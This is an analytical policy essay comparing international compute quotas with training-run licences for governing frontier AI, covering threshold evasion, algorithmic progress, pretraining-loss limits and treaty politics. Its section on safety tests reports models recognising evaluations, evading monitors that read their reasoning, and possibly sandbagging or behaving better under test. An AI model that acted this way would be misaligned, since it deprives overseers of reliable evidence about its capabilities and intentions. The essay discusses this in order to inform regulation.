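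The loss from splitting a training run across a few large sites may now be very small. Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get without laying new cables. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation over such links. In tests, Gemma 4 models trained with the new method scored 64.1% on average, compared with 64.4% for those trained conventionally. The method can also combine older and newer chips in one run. A 12-billion-parameter model is small, so the result doesn't prove that the loss would stay this low at the frontier, but treaty negotiators and companies with data centres in several countries should take it seriously.

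Training over the ordinary internet, with participants who come and go, is much further behind. The largest such run according to its developers is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*. Anyone could join, though participants were expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used

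6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations,

about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional data centre. It did worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is a respectable model but an old-fashioned one.

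A smaller run gives the clearest measure of the efficiency loss. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63% as much data per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same work. The model was nearly as good as one trained centrally.

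Epoch AI calculates that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued from late 2025, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will catch up this decade, mainly because it would be hard to gather enough chips. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of only 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin is a more worrying comparison, because its miners have equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

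But if a treaty's threshold is low, a network can reach it without matching the frontier. The network that trained Covenant-72B was running at about 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second in late 2025. At that speed, it would reach 10^24 operations, where Miotti's treaty would prohibit training, in 13 days, and 10^25, where ControlAI would require a licence, in a little over four months.

A government trying to evade a treaty could also do much better than volunteers. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for data centres. Eight such sites would have 40,000 H100s. Even with the 1.5-fold loss, they could complete the equivalent of a 10^26-operation run in about 109 days, whereas one site alone would need 19 months. If the developer rented each site from a different cloud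 company, no company would see more than about 2 × 10^25 operations. Cloud companies would therefore have to report customers whose compute use is well below the licensing threshold, and regulators in different countries would have to compare the reports.

Training over the internet also makes it unclear who should hold the licence. In the Pluralis run, each contributor's machine held only a slice of the model. But someone usually runs the central parts of the system. Pluralis Research decided which machines could join, and the Covenant participants exchanged their updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, an American company. A regulator could give orders to either company, though future networks might be designed to work without them.

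### Staying below the threshold

Pooling compute doesn't help a developer avoid a run licence, because the run needs permission wherever its chips are, but splitting the work into stages might. Suppose a licence is necessary above 10^26 operations, and a developer trains a model in five stages of 5 × 10^25 operations each. If the regulator looks at each stage separately, none needs a licence, although the model has used 2.5 × 10^26 operations by the end. If the regulator adds the stages up, the developer needs permission before the third.

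Developers can also start from an existing model, or train a small model on the output of a large one, which researchers call distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing a model in ways like these can cut the compute for a new one by up to a factor of ten. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saves 20–76% of the compute. These are rough figures from experiments designed for other purposes. Developers also have legitimate commercial reasons to use the same techniques, so a regulator could seldom tell whether a developer was using them to evade the rules.

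The obvious remedy is to count all the compute in a model's history. The EU's AI Act does this in part. Its threshold covers the cumulative compute used for training, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating artificial training data. But Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the Act doesn't address models built from other models that were themselves below the threshold. The American order of 2023 left it unclear whether even fine-tuning counted.

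Aguirre's method would count all the compute that went into a model, but it would also cover a vast number of harmless projects. If a company publishes a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and a student spends an afternoon adjusting it, the student's version would count as having used at least that many operations. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

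Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore ignore fine-tuning until it adds up to more than 15% of the original training compute. They base this figure on the statistical relationship between compute and a model's errors in predicting text. Increasing compute by 14.4% lowers the error by about 2%, which is roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can distinguish from chance. Ordinary fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, so the student would be exempt.

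But average error may be a poor guide to what fine-tuning achieves. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1–1% of the original compute. Reinforcement learning can also add skills that barely affect a model's error in predicting text. An exemption of 15% seems too generous for a very large model. If a model was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a developer could use another 7.5 × 10^25 without a licence. A fixed limit on new compute, say 10^24 operations, would still exempt the student but allow a large developer much less unlicensed compute.

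Cumulative counting also depends on records that may not exist. A developer who trains on text from another company's chatbot usually doesn't know how many operations were used to build that chatbot, and the internet now contains a lot of text that models wrote. A treaty might have to ignore material from before a certain date and require developers to publish a compute figure with each later model.

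Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest a simpler rule for distillation, under which a model distilled from one above the threshold is subject to the same obligations, whatever its size. They were worried about companies that train a large model, never release it and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. A run licence would already cover the large model, provided licences were also required for models meant for internal use.

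Inference is harder to deal with. Instead of training a larger model, a developer can run a smaller one for longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26, but each answer would cost much more. That would be too expensive for a free chatbot but perhaps acceptable for designing a weapon or doing AI research. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking inference into account when calculating thresholds, but a regulator who approves a training run can't know how long someone will later run the model on each question. A quota on chips held handles this better because it also counts the chips used for inference.

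### Moving to a country without licences

A developer that can't get a licence at home could rent chips in a country outside the agreement without moving its staff. It could then easily bring the trained model home. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter is a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Quotas have the same gap if they count chips by location, because chips in a non-member country don't count towards any country's quota.

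Climate policy has the best evidence on this kind of leakage, and the evidence is mixed. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) estimated that Kyoto commitments caused an increase of about 8% in the carbon emitted to make a country's imports from countries without commitments. But *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that the European Union's emissions trading system had moved production abroad. Many European manufacturers received free allowances and faced fairly low carbon costs, which may be why they stayed.

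AI developers would have a stronger reason to leave than those manufacturers did, because a refused licence would stop a run altogether, while a carbon price only made production somewhat more expensive. Developers could also move faster, since they can rent chips as soon as they are available, while moving a steelworks takes years. The 8% figure is therefore a poor forecast for compute, and probably too low for any agreement that did nothing to prevent relocation.

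However, the agreement could make relocation much less attractive. Members could require their companies to get a licence wherever they train, and ban the sale of models trained without one. They could also refuse to supply chips to countries that don't license training. Most countries have to import their AI chips from companies in the United States or its allies, whereas the Kyoto Protocol's members had no comparable control over the world's furnaces.

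This wouldn't work against a country that already has plenty of chips and can make more. At the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents of compute, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a day and a half if all of it worked together. If China stayed outside the agreement, a refusal in California or London would mainly determine which country trained the model.

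## Which rule tracks the danger more closely

Even if every country joined an agreement and nobody cheated, it could fail by limiting the wrong thing. Whether it did would depend on what governments wanted from it and on how closely compute tracks danger.

### Four aims

Governments might want to stop anyone from training a model above a danger threshold, slow AI progress in general, limit how many actors reach the frontier, or keep a balance between rivals. Quotas and licences serve these aims very differently.

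| Aim | National quota | Run licence |
|---|---|---|
| No model above a danger line | Poor | Good, while the threshold matches the danger |
| Slower progress overall | Fair | Poor |
| Few actors at the frontier | Fair between countries, poor within them | Good, if the regulator issues few licences |
| Balance between rivals | Good for chips, poor for algorithms | Poor |

A danger line is a level of ability that no AI system should reach, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A licence applies directly to the training run that might cross that line, while a quota can rule out the run only if the quota is tiny. To make a run of 10^26 operations impossible within a year, a treaty would have to keep every country below about 8,000 H100s. The United States would have to give up 99.94% of its 14.4 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 1.8 × 10^29 operations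 a year, about 360 times what it took to train Grok 4. Any quota that left enough chips for ordinary customers would leave far more than enough for one dangerous run.

Licences are less useful for slowing progress, because developers find most improvements through experiments, which are usually much smaller than any licensing threshold. A developer without a licence could continue its experiments and apply the results to smaller models. A quota limits the total compute available for experiments and everything else, but the country still decides how to divide it. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so under a frozen total it could have roughly doubled its research compute by turning customers away. Losing the revenue would deter most companies, though perhaps not a government project.

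A regulator that wanted few developers at the frontier could issue few licences, and the proposal for MAGIC, a multinational laboratory, would allow only one. Quotas keep out countries with a small allowance but don't limit the number of developers in a country with a large one. The American stock of chips is enough for 1,800 companies with 8,000 H100s each, and each company could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year.

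A quota is better for maintaining balance between rivals because the treaty can set the ratio of their chips. Under licensing, the United States and China would face the same ceiling on each run, but the United States would still have about seven times as many chips if the agreement collapsed. Even a fixed ratio of chips wouldn't guarantee the same ratio of capabilities, though, because one side may have better algorithms.

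The aims also conflict. A ceiling that holds back the leader gives everyone else time to catch up, so it could increase the number of actors at the frontier. A single laboratory would keep that number as low as possible, but it would have no rival to balance it.

### Whether compute measures danger

Both designs rest on the premise that more compute means more danger, and there was good evidence for it. Researchers had found that a model's error in predicting text falls steadily as developers add compute and data, and that a lower error usually goes with better practical abilities. Regulators could therefore predict roughly how capable a model from a larger run would be, and they had to watch only the few companies that could afford such a run.

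Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these rules would become less effective if developers found ways to improve their models other than enlarging pretraining (the first large training run). Caputo thought that the gains from larger pretraining runs might be running out, and that methods such as "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, would replace them.

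The first half of this forecast has not held up, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since early 2026 than it did before. But the warning about regulation was sound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, so a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have missed it.

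The most direct evidence against the premise came in December 2026 from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

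The claim covers most, but not all, of the models that Anthropic released in one year. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from the company that the claim includes post-training. It leaves out the experiments that led to the models. If a smaller model learned from a larger one's output, Aguirre's method would also count the larger model's operations, and the total could be well above 10^26.

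The claim could also be true if Anthropic's strongest models used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did, and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov previously estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, but now thinks it may have used 16-bit arithmetic and half as many chips as that estimate assumed. Even well-informed outsiders can evidently misjudge the compute used in a completed run by a factor of several.

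Still, the disclosure weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26 operations, where California's law begins. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a rule based on that figure alone could miss some quite capable models. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That makes the recommendation somewhat more credible, since companies don't often ask for rules that cover more of their own products.

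The worry for an international agreement is that hidden projects become easier. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal in which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. This would be safe only while inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a model near the frontier, the smallest site that satellites can reliably find could train one in about ten months.

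Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Suppose the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26 operations, and matching its successors would take more. This is a fair point about the present, but it is less reassuring if the methods keep improving.

### The same capability two years later

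Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. Their estimate was about sixfold a year. If a capability costs 10^26 operations today, its cost after t years is then

10^26 / 6^t.

After two years this comes to 10^26 / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations. One H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations a year in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed, so the developer would need

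2.8 × 10^24 / 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 220 H100s for a year.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s working for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 1.3 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 220 | 0.2 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 | 0.04 MW |

To keep the capability out of reach, a regulator would have to lower the threshold by about 14% every month. Anthropic's proposed change from 10^26 to 10^25 would make up for roughly 15 months of progress. Each reduction also makes inspection harder. By Shavit's method, a threshold of 10^25 requires 232 inspectors, and a threshold of 2.8 × 10^24 would require about 835, even if the world's stock of chips stopped growing.

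A quota weakens at the same rate. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and the United States keeps 14.4 million H100-equivalents, in two years it could train 36 times as many models at today's level, or one that would have needed 36 times as much compute with today's methods. Better algorithms could also upset the balance of chips between rivals. At that rate of improvement, a lead in algorithms of less than five months would make up for having half as many chips, and a lead of 13 months would offset the present American advantage of about seven to one.

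These figures depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At threefold a year, the compute needed after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or about 880 H100s running for a year. At tenfold, it would be 10^24, or about 80 H100s. Ho and colleagues measured past progress, and a treaty that slowed research would presumably slow future progress. But IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow.

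The calculation also assumes that the gains apply to small runs as well as large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes a run at 10^25 four times as efficient. If much of the sixfold gain depends on scale in this way, a developer reproducing a large model with a small run will save less compute than the table suggests. The effect is probably modest here, because the run needed after two years is only 36 times smaller than the original.

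A more important assumption is that the developer knows the best methods. The leading companies try hard to keep theirs secret. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A group with 220 H100s and no access to these methods would have to rediscover, buy or steal them, or wait for someone to publish them.

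### The compute behind the final run

Discovering the methods takes far more compute than using them, which is the best reply to the argument that compute no longer matters. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s. A run of 10^26 operations would use only 0.7% of what those chips could do in a year. The rest could go to serving customers, generating training data and testing thousands of ideas, most of which presumably fail.

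The cost of repeating a known result can therefore fall sixfold a year while the cost of being first keeps rising. Limits on large amounts of compute can slow the leaders, but they do little to stop followers who know the method. This is some comfort to someone mainly worried about a race among the largest companies, but not to someone worried about a terrorist group with a few hundred chips.

If discovery is the stage to slow down, research compute is a better target than the final run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs to research combine:

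rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI as well as by people. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have increased its research compute to keep up with its more productive researchers. Including this increase in the model lowers AI's share to below half, which strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

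The most detailed proposal for such a limit is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic now support some form of it. In the paper's example, a company spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities, with 64% going to research and development and 2% to answering customers whose conversations later become training data. Under pacing, the 66% falls to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises to 51%.

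Each company would keep a log of every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the time, the model and the data. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, with short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those classed as not improving capabilities, and an outside auditor would check them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes that Anthropic publish how it divides its compute, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee it.

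In Tadepalli's model, cutting research compute from 66% to 20% would reduce the rate of progress to

(20 / 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

of what it had been, if research labour stayed the same. But the AI agents that do part of the labour run on the same restricted chips. If all labour fell in proportion to compute, progress would drop to about 30% of its earlier rate. The answer is probably somewhere in between, so the proposal would slow a company down a good deal without stopping it.

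The slowdown would also wear off, because the limit is a share of the company's total compute. If that total tripled every year, as the world's stock did in 2025, then after about 13 months 20% of it would be as much compute as 66% was at the start. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a fixed cap on total research compute instead, which would avoid this problem. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a blunter temporary measure that would require companies to spend all their compute on inference. That would be simpler to enforce, but would also stop safety research that requires training.

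Capabilities research is hard to define. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A project to make models follow instructions more reliably would therefore compete for the same 20% as a project to make them better at hacking. A narrower definition would protect safety research but let companies relabel other capabilities work as safety. Companies could also avoid the limit by doing research on chips that belong to someone else.

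Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand such tricks, but they expect stronger auditing to keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If this means 6% of all the company's compute, the error at OpenAI would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 13 training runs a year of 10^26 operations each. An error of that size hardly matters for slowing the company down, but it matters a lot if one of those runs could produce a catastrophe.

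An international agreement could turn this proposal into a national quota on development compute, which each government would divide among its companies. That would be a better way to slow progress than a quota on all chips, but inspectors would have to do more than count chips.

### A limit on pretraining loss

Another way to deal with algorithmic progress is to limit the result of training instead of the compute used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that training a model is largely data compression, and that developers should compare their models by how well they compress data.

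The measure is called loss. Before each word or part of a word (a token), the model assigns a probability to every possible next one, and

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token).

A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. At 60% the loss is about 0.51, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e^loss, which is 2 in the first case, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

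Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki predicts that further transformative capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

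A model line could move through that range quickly. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. At the earlier rate, a model line would take eleven months to go from 0.70 to 0.68, and at the recent rate about seven weeks. The recent rate is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

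A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on operations because nobody has to lower the loss threshold each month to keep up with better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the developer still reaches the limit at the same point.

Kaplan welcomes the proposal as an addition to other measures but has three objections to relying on it. The first is that pretraining loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures, which come from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

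| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz writes that pretraining is less than half of what matters.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise a model's measured loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but subtler changes, such as training the model to predict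 several tokens at a time, might also have honest purposes. Companies normally want a low loss, so OpenAI's published figures are unlikely to be too high on purpose, but a binding limit would give companies a reason to want a higher loss.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic's models practise tasks for reward in thousands of environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a badly designed limit could slow progress yet make the resulting models more dangerous. Kaplan's employer has a commercial interest in what the rules count, but the scores for o3 and GPT-4.5 support at least the premise that reinforcement learning can substitute for pretraining.

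Comparing companies is an easier problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. A regulator could measure loss per character instead. Larsen and colleagues think that a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data.

Larsen and colleagues worry more that unused algorithmic improvements will accumulate if companies are barred from training better models but can keep improving their algorithms. A company that left the agreement could then catch up very quickly, and someone could also steal the improvements. Limits on research compute create a similar risk, since a company can reassign its other chips to research in a day. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit because it would delay dangerous capabilities and establish a standard that governments or companies could extend.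 They also warn that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

A limit on loss works best as a condition in a licence. The developer can forecast the loss before the run, and inspectors can read it at each checkpoint and halt training when it reaches the limit. This requires access to the model, which a government might refuse if it distrusts its rival's inspectors.

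### Safety tests as grounds for a licence

Kaplan would add measurements of what a model can do after training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These track the danger much more closely than any count of operations does. They would help a regulator only if the tests were reliable, and their recent record is not encouraging.

To approve a licence on the basis of capabilities, the regulator needs evidence of an upper bound on what the model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to establish one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't set an upper bound with them. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and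 a small amount of information from Anthropic. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this will become normal, while companies continue to justify releasing models partly by claiming such bounds.

Intentions are harder to test than abilities. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that Anthropic's models posed a low risk as of July of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

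That reasoning can't support many future licences, because each new model weakens it. The argument that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe depends on an upper bound on its capabilities, and METR could not establish one for Mythos 5 by testing alone. Without that bound, the argument has to rest on the safeguards and the training, which Jurkovic and colleagues considered the weaker part.

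Their review was fairly small. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A regulator with legal powers could demand much more, including the model itself, and might reach firmer conclusions in either direction.

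But better access doesn't settle every dispute. METR had extensive private data when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the risk that AI would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a licence had depended on that threshold, the two sides could have spent months arguing about whether it still applied.

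Models can also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of this than were seen in earlier models. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of being tested and trained as pretraining improves. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may recognise tests more often, and may have stronger hidden capabilities, than it believes.

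A model that knows it is in a test could behave better than usual or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task. Some invented numbers show how much this weakens a good result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes the test. If a misaligned model passes only one time in ten, the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%.

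If the misaligned model recognises the test and passes nine times in ten, the same calculation gives 9.1%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the test.

A failed test is much better evidence than a passed one. A model that helps a tester design a pathogen has shown that it can, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Safety tests are therefore better grounds for suspending a run or refusing the next one than for approving one. A quota requires no judgement about a model's safety, which is an advantage while the tests are this poor. But a country under a quota could use its whole allowance to enlarge a model that had failed every test.

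## What governments could accept

Governments would have to sign an agreement and stay in it, and what they give up would depend on the design. Under a quota, a government would publicly agree to a fixed share of the world's computing power. International licensing of training runs would instead require it to let foreigners stop a project it may consider vital.

### Writing shares into a treaty

A quota would write each country's share of the world's AI compute into a treaty, and there is no neutral way to choose the shares. If the treaty kept current shares (nearly three quarters for the United States and about a tenth for China), a Chinese leader would have to accept one chip for every seven American ones. Equal shares would favour almost all countries, but an American president would have to defend giving up nearly all of the United States' chips. A licence threshold for training runs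 avoids this argument on paper, because the same number applies everywhere.

In practice that number would suit the United States, which would keep its sevenfold lead in chips. A rival that wants parity should therefore prefer a quota, as long as the ratio moves in its favour, and would also want access to chips. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American export controls partly to the idea of compute governance, so Chinese negotiators have some reason to see any limit on chips as containment.

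American opponents of parity argue that the US lead protects more than profits. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because the leaders will shape the rules for AI, and it calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Another argument is that a lead makes safety easier, because a country comfortably ahead can stop to test a model without falling behind, while two equal rivals may each fear that any pause will make them lose the race. This works only if the leader does slow down, and President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown in September by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

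A freeze at current levels could leave both the United States and China feeling that they had lost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, the United States would give up far more growth than China would. But Chinese leaders would see the freeze as ending any hope of catching up.

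Countries with few chips would have different complaints. If quotas capped them at their current holdings, they would always have to buy computing power from countries with more chips. One analyst expected the American quotas of 2025 to cause resentment. A run licence would hardly affect these countries at first, because few of them could reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. But they would object that they share the danger from large models and have no vote on them. If a model approved in Washington helped someone release a pathogen, the disease would spread to other countries.

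These countries might therefore ask for seats on the licensing body, or for quotas by population that they could sell. India's share of a frozen stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would be about 3.5 million. If the allowance for one chip rented for $1,000 a year, a price invented for this example, India could earn up to $3.5 billion a year. American companies would pay $13.6 billion a year for the allowances they lacked, less than half the cost of the largest data centre. The real price would probably be much higher, because a frozen total makes allowances scarce. Congress might also object more to the principle of paying for allowances than to the amount.

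### Who may stop a national project

An international licensing body would need to see a developer's training plans, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. The same agencies seem very unlikely to let Chinese officials read the plans for the next American model.

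The licensing body would also need a voting rule. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could block the other's training runs, and the body might approve very few. That would please people who want a halt, but it would give both governments a reason not to join. Under majority voting, countries without frontier projects could together stop an American or Chinese project that had cost tens of billions of dollars. Both powers have vetoes in the UN Security Council and would probably insist on them here.

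If each country issued its own licences, no foreign body could refuse its developers one, but each government would have to trust the other's regulator. An American regulator would answer to a president who wants to win the AI race, and a Chinese one to the Communist Party, so each side would suspect the other of approving everything.

Aviation has a partial solution. Countries license their own airlines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization audits the national regulators. Governments can also act on their own. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded its rating of Mexico's oversight, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until the FAA restored the rating in 2023. A chip-exporting country could similarly refuse to sell chips to countries whose AI regulators failed an audit. This would be a serious threat to Malaysia but a weaker one to China.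 Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them.

### Licences and the companies already ahead

Critics of licensing fear that the leading companies will use it to keep others out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain regulation for their own benefit. Critics can also cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability.

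Fixed costs could exclude smaller companies even if nobody intended it. Assume that an application costs $10 million in tests, security work and lawyers, and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The application then adds very different amounts to the cost of a run:

| Size of run | Cost of chips | Added by the application |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations | $700 million | 1.4% |
| 10^26 operations | $140 million | 7% |
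| 10^25 operations | $14 million | 71% |

A threshold of 10^26 would exempt the smallest of these developers. But a regulator that lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms will bring smaller companies under the rules each time. These companies will have less money for compliance, and the regulator will probably have hired many of its experts from companies that already have licences.

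Licences could also favour closed models over open ones. A regulator may reasonably require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters. China presents itself as a pioneer of open-source AI, and its commerce ministry already accuses the United States of trying to monopolise the industry. China could easily see this requirement as protection for OpenAI and Anthropic.

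Regulators could reduce these effects by charging fees in proportion to compute and publishing standard tests that anyone can run. The objection also applies to quotas. Licensing leaves the chip market open, but under a fixed national total, a newcomer could get chips only from someone who already had an allowance, most likely one of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

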